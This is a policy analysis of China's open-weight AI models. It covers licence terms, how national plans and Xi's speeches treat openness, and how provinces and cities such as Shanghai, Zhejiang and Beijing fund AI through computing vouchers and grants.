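# Open-Weight AI Models in China and the Role of Regional Labs in National Policy

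## Open weights, Chinese policymaking and the kinds of lab involved

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Since 2025 most of the leading ones have come from China. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, reports that 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best open model from the United States in a public ranking of chatbots on 4 December 2025. The Chinese government has endorsed open technology in its plans since at least 2017, and Chinese cities and provinces pay for research institutes that train models. These plans and institutes do not necessarily explain the leading models, most of which come from private companies. The best known of these companies, DeepSeek, appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support.

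### What a download contains

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on many examples. Releasing the weights means posting them as files. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot posted a newer flagship model there in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

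The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights under a presidential order, identified three consequences of releasing the weights instead. Users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch. The developer can no longer see what users do, and it cannot withdraw the model because anyone with a copy can pass it on. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, which suits hospitals and banks but makes misuse harder to monitor.

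Many developers offer the same model both as downloadable weights and through an API. DeepSeek releases the weights of its V4 model under a standard open licence, while customers of its API must accept the company's terms of service. The difference can matter commercially within days. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Few individuals could host a model that large, so permission to run a model is most useful to those who have the compute, meaning the chips and computing time.

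A derivative model is one made by further training or altering published weights. Alibaba says its Qwen family has more than 300,000 derivatives, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires only the stronger model's outputs, not its weights, so closed models can be distilled too. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's require express approval for training such models, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Developers can also combine the two techniques. In 2025, DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model by training published Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1.

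Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source in the strict sense. The best-known definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some researchers would also require the data itself. Leading developers seldom release this much, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers the term "open-weight" for most models that people call open source. Moonshot also uses the narrower term. Chinese policy texts often use "open source" instead. In a government plan, that phrase may refer to weights alone, and a developer can then satisfy it while keeping its data and training code private.

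### What the licences allow

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, borrowed from software, that let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell a model, and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Only Apache includes an explicit patent licence, which lapses if the user sues over patents in the work (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026).

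Restrictive licences leave the weights available but attach conditions to names, uses or size. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) groups them as "community" licences. Meta's Llama is the usual example. Anyone who distributes a model built with Llama 4 must put "Llama" at the start of its name, and the published terms have withheld rights to the multimodal versions from companies based in the European Union, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists a threshold of 700 million users among Meta's conditions for Llama 3.

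Licences for Chinese models first loosened, then tightened for some flagships. Meinhardt and colleagues found that terms became more permissive between 2024 and 2025: Alibaba had limited two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek went from a custom licence for V3 to MIT for R1. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares five leading companies and shows that their licences had diverged by August 2026.

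| Model | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Own | Sellers of model access whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Own | Sellers of model access or AI work assistants whose group revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months |
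| MiniMax M3 | Own | Commercial users whose product earns more than $20 million a year |

Moonshot AI counts the whole corporate group's revenue, not just what K3 brings in, and exempts internal use. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to K3 owes nothing, while a giant cloud company must negotiate before its first sale. The clause applies to few companies in China so far. SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. Alibaba has since gone further by requiring a licence from every business of these two types, however small, for its experimental model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. All of these models remain open-weight, since anyone may still download and modify them, but businesses are less free to resell them at scale.

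### How a policy travels

Broadly, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set aims. Ministries turn the aims into measures, and provinces and cities write their own plans and pay for much of the work. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a system that sets priorities, raises money for them, and disciplines the firms and local governments expected to carry them out.

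*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the science ministry coordinated the State Council's 2017 AI plan while provinces and cities launched strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies. Much less detailed central policies can also prompt local action. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan called AI Plus, the programme for bringing AI into industry and public services, a "policy meme" because it did not yet assign duties to ministries. Liaoning Province had nonetheless responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027, centred on Shenyang and Dalian. The State Council issued the programme's formal text in August 2025.

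Companies can influence a measure while a ministry is still drafting it. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public and Baidu lobbied quietly. The final rules of July 2023 were softer, and the economic planning commission had joined as second signatory, which in Chinese practice indicates that it had influence over the decision.

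Local governments do most of China's public spending. Liu, in *增长5.7%!科学技术支出11505亿元*, cites finance ministry figures showing that they accounted for 24.4 trillion yuan of the country's 28.5 trillion in general public expenditure in 2024, about 86 percent. These figures cover all areas, including schools and pensions, and the local share includes money transferred from Beijing. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes local support for AI, including model subsidies, offers to attract talent, and compute vouchers, which subsidise companies' purchases of computing time. Cheng (2025) found that local governments rely more on such financial support than on commands to bring AI firms into line with central aims.

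Policy ideas also move from local to central government. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that Beijing's city government and several provinces had initiatives for artificial general intelligence from 2020, well before the AI Plus text. Local governments also raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard for the capacity of the local grid, and the new five-year plan tries to stop this waste, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Provincial targets are therefore good evidence of what officials thought the central government wanted, but weaker evidence of actual need.

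### Three kinds of organisation

A state-backed regional lab is a research institute that a city or province founded or mainly funds. Guangdong Province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Lab in 2018, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. Legally, it is a "new R&D institute", a public research body with looser rules on staffing and funding and a duty to work with industry. Shanghai AI Lab is another state-backed institute. Kyle Chan, who writes the newsletter High Capacity, thinks such labs contribute mainly through basic research, industry standards and training talent.

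Private developers are companies that train models, whether or not the state holds shares in them. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the publicly traded Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang Province, but the city did not create either of them. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, is harder to classify because it came out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from state entities as well as from Alibaba and Tencent. Officials can still intervene in privately owned companies. After DeepSeek's success, Zhejiang authorities reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.

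State-owned firms, such as the carriers China Telecom and China Mobile, have been more visible as builders of computing centres and users of other organisations' models. All three kinds of organisation sometimes work together. In July 2023 Shanghai AI Lab took the lead in a group drafting national standards for large language models. The group also included Baidu, Alibaba and China Mobile.

Of the 25 highest-ranked open models in the December 2025 chatbot ranking, 23 were Chinese, all from private developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the delivery company Meituan. This fits the judgement in RAND's *Full Stack* that private technology firms drove most of the growth in Chinese AI, with help from the state. State institutes are absent from the list, but they may still have contributed to research methods or trained engineers, which a chatbot ranking does not measure.

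"Regional lab" can mean a public institute, such as Peng Cheng Lab, or a private company that happens to be in a region, such as DeepSeek. What regional labs contributed depends on which kind is meant. One can ask what public money bought at the institute, but the question for the company is whether local policy affected a business with its own funds and its own reasons to publish. Statistics by country cannot separate the two. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), for instance, counts a model family as Chinese if its original developer has its headquarters in China, which puts a city's institute and a hedge fund's offshoot in the same category.

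### The two shocks of late 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, five years after the State Council's plan.

The chip controls did less harm at first than people feared. Singer and Sheehan call their impact modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody could know that in 2022, when China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent. The leadership became more willing to give up some control over AI in return for faster progress, so the AI rules it issued in 2023 were softer.

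Many early Chinese models used Meta's Llama and its architecture. Chinese firms and labs had produced 79 large models by May 2023. MERICS notes that many later models also built on Llama and similar American designs, and that their developers released them as open models in turn. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's national advisory body, complained in 2024 that a "battle of a hundred models" had scattered scarce compute, and he wanted the state to coordinate computing resources. Technologists and officials also worried that Washington might extend its controls to open-source software, and the government increased its support for Chinese alternatives such as the code-sharing site Gitee.

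### A four-step test for a measure

A policy can stop at several points before it affects which models appear on Hugging Face. An authority may write a measure down without anyone funding it or carrying it out, and a measure that is carried out may not change what developers release. Plans and notices are easy to find, while budgets and finished projects are somewhat harder to find. Evidence of an effect on releases is the scarcest, because it requires some reason to think that a developer would otherwise have kept a model closed, released a different one or chosen other terms.

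China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, show how a measure can be adopted but not enforced. They required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan count among the provisions too vague to enforce. The rules also gave users control over personalisation, which a regulator could check, and platforms added a switch for turning recommendations off.

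## What national policy documents say about openness

China's national plans express support for openness in AI. In 2025 the State Council explicitly asked for the open release of models, though it used verbs such as "support" and "encourage" and did not order any developer to publish weights. The same plans also contain instructions for officials to keep AI secure and controllable, so analysts disagree about how firm the support for open release is.

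### The domestic plans

The last of the four basic principles in the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is "Open-Source and Open". Under that heading, the State Council told officials to "advocate the concept of open-source sharing" and to promote sharing between military and civilian researchers, according to the translation in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). It also wanted open-source platforms for hardware and software. The drafters could not have had large language models in mind, because the Google paper that led to them had only just appeared, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* At the time, "open source" covered code, hardware designs and shared research in general.

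The Ministry of Science and Technology was to carry out the plan through a new office. The State Council named existing public funds and private investors as sources of funding, and the plan's funding section did not make support conditional on openness. Singer and Sheehan found that the plan mainly redirected government venture capital towards AI. Officials created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and these could reach inland areas that had no private investors.

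*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 the 14th Five-Year Plan encouraged open-source communities and wider sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets. The State Council's AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 went further and gave open source its own section. Despite their name, the Opinions are instructions to provinces and ministries. They encourage the "open release of models, tools and datasets", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*.

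In the most specific measure in that section, the State Council encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and the assessment of academic staff. It set no deadline for doing so. The measure could matter at a university, but it has little bearing on whether a company releases its flagship model.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus. One of its officials said the Opinions were meant to address problems including low open-source activity and too much emphasis on hardware. The Opinions call for more public funding and better use of government procurement for AI as a whole, but they give no figure and reserve no share for open models.

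In the Government Work Report for 2026, Premier Li Qiang similarly promised support for open-source AI communities and "a vibrant open-source ecosystem". The National People's Congress approved the report on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026). He gave no sum for this support, although elsewhere he set aside 200 billion yuan from special treasury bonds for equipment upgrades. During the same session, Wang Jian, who directs the state-backed Zhejiang Lab and founded Alibaba's cloud business, took "open source" here to mean open weights. In an interview for Jiang's *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (2026), Wang argued that developers who release weights are sharing the computing power and electricity used to train them, which can cost far more than writing code.

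The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the State Council drafted from recommendations by the Party's Central Committee, is the first since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere* lists "open-source AI ecosystems" among the plan's development goals. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) notes the plan's cautious language. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models in one index that March. Li's summary of the plan's 109 major projects includes areas such as industrial capacity, frontier research and infrastructure, but does not list open source as a category.

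The numerical targets in these plans concern other things:

| Plan | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | Core AI industry worth more than 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan | 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
| AI Plus Opinions | Adoption of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications above 70 percent, then 90 percent | 2027 and 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Research spending up by at least 7 percent a year; core digital industries at 12.5 percent of GDP | 2026–30 |

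China could meet all these targets with closed models. Core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the 2017 plan's target for that year, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). The adoption targets are harder to check because the State Council did not define whose adoption counts. Geopolitechs takes the 70 percent target to mean people in China, but it could also refer to companies or devices. Open models may help reach this target, since businesses can adapt them cheaply. In that case the government would value openness as a means to wider use, and might support it only while it served that purpose.

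### Openness as an offer to other countries

In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a single line encouraging open-source AI. The initiative also called for assistance to developing countries and criticized countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", which Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, considers a clear reference to the United States.

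In July 2025, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a Global AI Governance Action Plan was also released (Geopolitechs, 2025). According to Jin and colleagues, the plan put more stress on cross-border open-source collaboration and shared AI resources. A month later, the AI Plus Opinions brought the same offer into domestic policy, describing AI as an "international public good" and promising to help Global South countries build their own capacity. These texts address other governments or Chinese officials, and none imposes a duty on Chinese developers.

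Xi spoke at the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), has one line on openness, a call to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the speech, the "historic opportunity" is the arrival of AI as a new engine of growth, and open source is one of several things to encourage in response. Chen, Hall and Baptista, reporting for Reuters, instead wrote that Xi had urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Sheehan reads the line as a restatement of existing policy. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to open models, because they are China's best selling point abroad.

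The speech was more specific about other kinds of help. Xi promised that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars for developing countries, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Sheehan thinks that 5,000 trainees could be a very modest programme. Sheehan also suspects that China will follow through less on these promises than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of foreign infrastructure projects, because the economy has slowed and government revenue has shrunk.

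WAICO was founded at the same conference and has its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Alex He's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but no Western state. It is meant to focus on training and technical assistance for developing countries, and Alex He expects China to provide much of the funding. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries. They see access to models as WAICO's main offer, and point out that members already have this access because the weights are online.

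The conference documents do not guarantee that access. Alex He finds no explicit commitment to open models in Xi's speech, the announcement of WAICO or the conference chair's statement. The chair's statement calls open source "an important path to the inclusive development of AI", but also says governments should respect companies' independent choices on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* takes this to mean that a company may close its models if it needs the revenue. WAICO's appeal is also uncertain. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls its offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations, which had little success. However, she wants to see a broader range of countries join.

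### Security in the same documents

Every main text that endorses openness also calls for control. In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and asked for a system to supervise and evaluate its security. The AI Plus Opinions have a section on monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In July 2026, Xi followed his point on openness with a second, that AI must be "secure and controllable". Webster traces the pairing to a formula Xi used in 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. The 2023 rules on generative AI put the pairing into law by committing the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

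The key terms can each mean several things. The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. According to Sheehan, "controllable" meant something like state control over the technology in the 2010s, and officials began using it in the early 2020s to refer also to the danger that humans could lose control of AI. Xi's "open source and openness", a four-character slogan, dates back to the 2017 plan. Before ChatGPT, state media applied it to cloud computing and datasets, The Strategist reports, and in March 2026 Xinhua used it for chip designs. "Openness" alone often refers to trade and investment. The government could therefore restrict the most advanced models and still keep the slogan, as long as it encouraged the sharing of older models, tools and data.

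The language on risk became stronger in 2026. Near the end of the speech Xi called for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS, writing for DigiChina, says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. Lu thinks it has moved up because Chinese models are now close to the best in the world. Xi introduced the passage with an old saying about wise people adapting to change. Sheehan tentatively reads this as a hint that policy could change with the technology.

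### A deliberate strategy or an unsettled balance

Cheung and Wang see support for open weights as a calculated response to American pressure. Chinese companies cannot obtain as much compute as their American rivals, so they release models and let developers elsewhere help improve them. Chinese chipmakers can then tune their products to the published weights, which reduces reliance on Nvidia's software. The US government also cannot legally control weights that are already public. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights, and it withdrew the rule before the requirement took effect.

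On this account, the strategy also brings influence abroad. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". Open weights also help security at home, because no foreign supplier can cut off the ministries and armed forces that use them.

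The documents support the link between openness and influence better than the link between openness and chip controls. The AI Plus Opinions, the diplomatic initiatives and Xi's speech all mention help for the Global South. But in the Opinions, the State Council discusses chips and open source in separate sections and does not connect them. The closest connection is the NDRC official's remark that the certainty of AI applications can offset uncertainty in the "external environments", which is an argument for using AI widely, whether the models are open or closed. Cheung and Wang base the link to chip controls largely on the views of academics and company founders, who may understand official thinking well but do not speak for the government.

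Jin and colleagues looked for the link in behaviour as well as in documents. They counted "forks", the copies of a public code repository that programmers make to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model repositories associated with China rose by 0.143 per repository, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around export controls on computing hardware. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and a popular new model released in the same weeks could produce a similar rise. They also found that both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls on high-performance chips tightened. China's 2017 plan came five years before the October 2022 controls, so the controls cannot have been the original reason for the policy, though they may well have given the leadership a reason to keep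 it.

Webster accepts that open models bring China exposure, goodwill and perhaps customers, and that they challenge expensive American competitors, but does not think the leadership has decided how to balance those gains against security. The government could stop a company from releasing weights by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider those models an unacceptable risk, though they could judge later models differently.

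Webster considers several dangers that might change officials' minds. Dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to do so, because anyone trying to reach a large audience in China must pass identity checks and surveillance, and running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese systems are a more plausible trigger, but an attacker would also need skill and computing resources, so a high score on a hacking test might not be enough to prompt a ban. A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might alarm leaders more, though they could require developers to remove dangerous training data or build in refusals before banning open models. Officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, because the leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind, which would give officials time to block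 a release.

Both accounts fit events so far, and they overlap, because Cheung and Wang themselves expect tiered governance, with free release for basic models and security reviews for the most advanced. They differ on how settled the present policy is, and here the evidence favours Webster. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The most restrictive option was barring public release. A government with a settled policy of releasing its best models would have had little reason to hold those meetings.

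### From official words to company decisions

Official texts are useful even when they impose no duty. Sheehan explains that people across the Chinese system quote Xi's words to advance their own aims, from regulatory disputes to major grant applications. Someone seeking public money for an open-source project can now quote Xi in the proposal. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference and wrote about it for DigiChina, describes officials' careful language on stage as guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. Developers can also take repeated endorsement as a sign that releasing weights is politically safe for now, which matters because Chinese authorities have punished technology companies severely.

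It is much harder to show that a policy document caused a lab to release a model's weights. Zhipu still kept its flagship model closed in 2024, when the State Council had been endorsing open source for seven years. Cheung and Wang quote a Zhipu product director who said the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1. The State Council issued the AI Plus Opinions seven months after R1, so it may have been endorsing what companies were already doing.

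Alibaba's decisions in 2026 are the best evidence of a direct effect. The company did not release the weights of Qwen3.7, but on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, it said that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist considers the speech the likely reason. But Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights, so Alibaba also had a competitive reason to open its model. Webster notes that when Alibaba published the weights of its largest model, it also followed Moonshot in charging resellers. The dates fit political pressure and commercial rivalry equally well, and only evidence from inside Alibaba could distinguish between them.

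## What provinces and cities promise

The national plans do not specify an amount of funding for open models. Provinces and cities do publish amounts, but most of the money is for developing and using AI, whether or not anyone releases a model. Shanghai, which has some of the most detailed figures, provides 1 billion yuan (about $147 million) a year in vouchers for computing time and offers up to 5 million yuan for a single open-source model.

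### The measures in four places

Zhejiang issued 27 measures on AI that took effect on 31 May 2025 and run through 2027. The Star's *Alibaba and DeepSeek's home province launches AI spending spree* reports grants of up to 30 million yuan for projects on foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) and specialised applications. Start-ups that spend more than 3 percent of their revenue on research can also get subsidies. The province hopes to attract more than 10 billion yuan in venture capital.

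The same programme touches on openness in its plans for assessing engineers. Zhejiang wants to attract more than ten "top AI talents" a year and is exploring new ways to judge them. Contributions to major open-source communities, citations of a person's code and experience tuning AI systems on thousands of chips would count as much as degrees, titles and awards. This could make open-source work more attractive to engineers, but it gives their employers no direct reason to release a model.

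Zhejiang named Hangzhou and Ningbo as the programme's core cities. In June 2025, Hangzhou set out to build a 100-billion-yuan AI industry fund by the end of the year and to cultivate two "world-class" foundation models, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). Ningbo, a port and manufacturing city, had already begun to organise its open-source developers, launching a "Spark Plan" in December 2024 and an open-source community, NBopen, in April 2025. China Daily's *Ningbo builds open-source ecosystem around manufacturing base* (2026) reports that NBopen has more than 2,400 members and has identified 222 local projects, 12 of which have joined a priority programme. The local projects include F5-TTS, a speech model from the carmaker Geely and two universities, though a project's inclusion does not show that the city funded it.

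Shanghai passed China's first provincial-level regulation to promote the AI industry, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), an article by reporters from the state magazine Outlook Weekly. Five city departments applied the regulation to large models in *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), promising special rewards for major results. In July 2025 the city's economy and informatization commission issued measures to expand the use of AI, with rates and ceilings for most kinds of support. A year later Shanghai added grants of up to 20 million yuan for industrial models, software and related projects, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026).

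The city has a separate plan for open source, dated 5 December 2025. Officials want the city to have one or two open-source communities with international influence, 100 companies that make money from open source, more than 200 good projects and over 3 million developers by 2027 (China Daily, *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system*, 2025). Zhu (2025), in *Shanghai to Launch Global Open-Source Hub*, adds that a special fund for core development tools was to start in 2026, but does not give its size.

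Beijing issued measures on general AI in May 2023, and its newer open-source plan runs from 2026 to 2028. Yang Na (2025), in *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*, reports targets of ten open-source projects with international influence, 30 leading domestic projects and 100 industry models in use. The city also promises support, set as a share of the actual purchase price, when an open-source project's commercial version first meets an important industry's need. Yang does not give the rate.

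A draft policy for Beijing's sub-centre, an administrative district in the east of the city, offers up to 1 million yuan to a company that gets a generative AI service onto the internet regulator's filing list and puts it to good use. The number of filings from a district may therefore partly reflect local rewards.

Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen and Guangzhou, announced subsidies for AI and robotics about a month before Zhejiang's programme. Tencent and Huawei have their headquarters in Shenzhen. The Star gives no amounts for these subsidies, so the table covers only the other three places.

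| Place | Instrument | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | Grant for a model or application project | Up to 30 million yuan |
| Hangzhou | AI industry fund | 100 billion yuan (target) |
| Shanghai | Computing vouchers | 600 million yuan in the 2025 measures; 1 billion a year by 2026 |
| Shanghai | Vouchers for using other companies' models | 300 million yuan in all; up to 50% of a contract, at most 5 million |
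| Shanghai | Vouchers for buying training data | 100 million yuan in all; up to 30% of a contract, at most 5 million |
| Shanghai | Grant for key technologies | Usually up to 30% of investment, at most 50 million yuan |
| Shanghai | New AI research institute | Up to 500 million yuan over 3–5 years |
| Shanghai | AI fund of funds | 10 billion yuan |
| Shanghai | Award for an open-source community, model or dataset | Up to 5 million yuan |
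| Beijing sub-centre (draft) | Computing vouchers | Up to 30% of a contract, at most 500,000 yuan a year |
| Beijing sub-centre (draft) | Data vouchers | 10% of yearly purchases, at most 1 million yuan |

These amounts are not directly comparable. A voucher covers part of a bill, while an investment fund buys shares and is meant to recover its money. A fund of funds invests in other funds, so the same yuan can be counted again when a smaller fund announces its size. Shanghai also supports developers in kind, through a data platform that holds 10,000 terabytes of datasets and connects 100,000 developers.

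### How a computing voucher works

Wenzhou, a coastal city in Zhejiang, published the terms of its vouchers in its government office's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). When companies, universities and research institutes rent "independent" computing power, which in Chinese policy means domestically controlled technology, their district government generally pays up to 30 percent of what they actually spend under the contract. It pays up to 10 percent for other computing power. No organisation can receive more than 500,000 yuan a year.

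If a start-up spends 1 million yuan in a year on computing time from a data centre with Chinese chips, the district can pay 300,000 yuan of the bill, compared with 100,000 for Nvidia chips. The subsidy is capped at 500,000 yuan, which a user of Chinese chips reaches at about 1.67 million yuan of spending. If the start-up later spends 4 million yuan on Chinese chips, the subsidy covers only 12.5 percent of the bill. The voucher therefore helps small users most and does little for a developer training a flagship model.

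Shanghai is more generous to young companies. The city pays up to 30 percent of the rent, and together with a district it can cover the full rent for up to a year. Outlook Weekly reports that companies can use the computing power first and pay later, and that some receive the subsidy without applying.

The voucher terms in both cities contain no condition about releasing weights, so developers of closed and open-weight models qualify on the same terms. Vouchers may still help open-weight models indirectly, because anyone who downloads a model needs computing power to run it. Shanghai's model vouchers are also neutral, subsidising customers whether they call another company's model through an API or run it on their own systems.

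### How much is tied to open release

Shanghai would have to give 200 open-source awards of the maximum size every year to match its spending on computing vouchers alone. An exact comparison is impossible because the July 2025 measures set no total for these awards, but the maximum grant for a key-technology project is ten times that for an open-source model, and the maximum for a new research institute is a hundred times as much. Developers can publish work funded by general grants, and some probably do, but the measures do not require it.

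The awards also go to models that have already been released and are in use. The commission's call for open-source communities and products, which closed on 8 August 2025, suggests how officials choose candidates. A model had to be available already on a mainstream platform in China or abroad and have at least 10,000 downloads in total. A general community needed 10,000 registered developers and a specialised one 1,000. Applicants also had to show evidence of influence, such as downloads, likes and the number of copies other developers had made. The prospect of 5 million yuan, a lot of money for a university team, might persuade one to publish a model, but it is unlikely to determine what Alibaba does with a flagship model.

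General provincial support can be large. In 2025 Zhejiang allotted 20.27 billion yuan to education, science and talent, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. Universities were to receive 9.55 billion, major research platforms 5.52 billion, research on core technologies 3.41 billion and recruitment 1.79 billion. These four items make up the whole sum, so there is no separate line for open source, though some of the money may support it. In July 2026 the province issued an open-source policy with targets of more than 50 good projects and over 150 open-source companies by 2027, but China Daily reports no budget for the policy.

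In all three places, the published support for AI in general is larger than the support tied to open release. That distinction may become less clear in Shanghai, where officials' December 2025 plan calls for using computing and model vouchers together to support an international open-source AI community. If the city gave cheaper computing to developers who publish in that community, it would begin using its largest voucher budget to reward openness directly.

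### Hosting platforms and foundations

The largest sites for publishing models and code are American. The Chinese alternatives are still much smaller, according to China Policy, an advisory firm. Gitee has around 14 million users, compared with 150 million for GitHub, its American counterpart. ModelScope holds around 170,000 models, compared with more than 2 million on Hugging Face.

Alibaba and the China Computer Federation, a professional association, started ModelScope, which has become part of Hangzhou's plans, though the city's published role is modest. A developer centre with shared workspaces and help for start-ups opened in one of Hangzhou's technology parks in November 2025, and more than 60 developers moved in within weeks. China Daily's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) gives no monetary figure for the centre. City officials say they will add data services,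 application testing and training.

AtomGit has closer ties to the central government. It is the hosting platform of the OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent helped set up in June 2020 with backing from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba and Huawei are among the foundation's largest donors. Xie Shaofeng, who became its chair in March 2026, had worked at the ministry for two decades.

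According to China Policy, companies would hand a project to such a foundation because state bodies and large businesses hesitate to depend on software that one company controls. A project managed by a foundation looks more like shared infrastructure, and state-owned firms can buy related products more easily. The clearest successes are operating systems such as openEuler, which accounted for 57.3 percent of new server operating systems in China in 2025. A foundation may matter less for a language model, since users can keep running the downloaded weights even if the developer withdraws.

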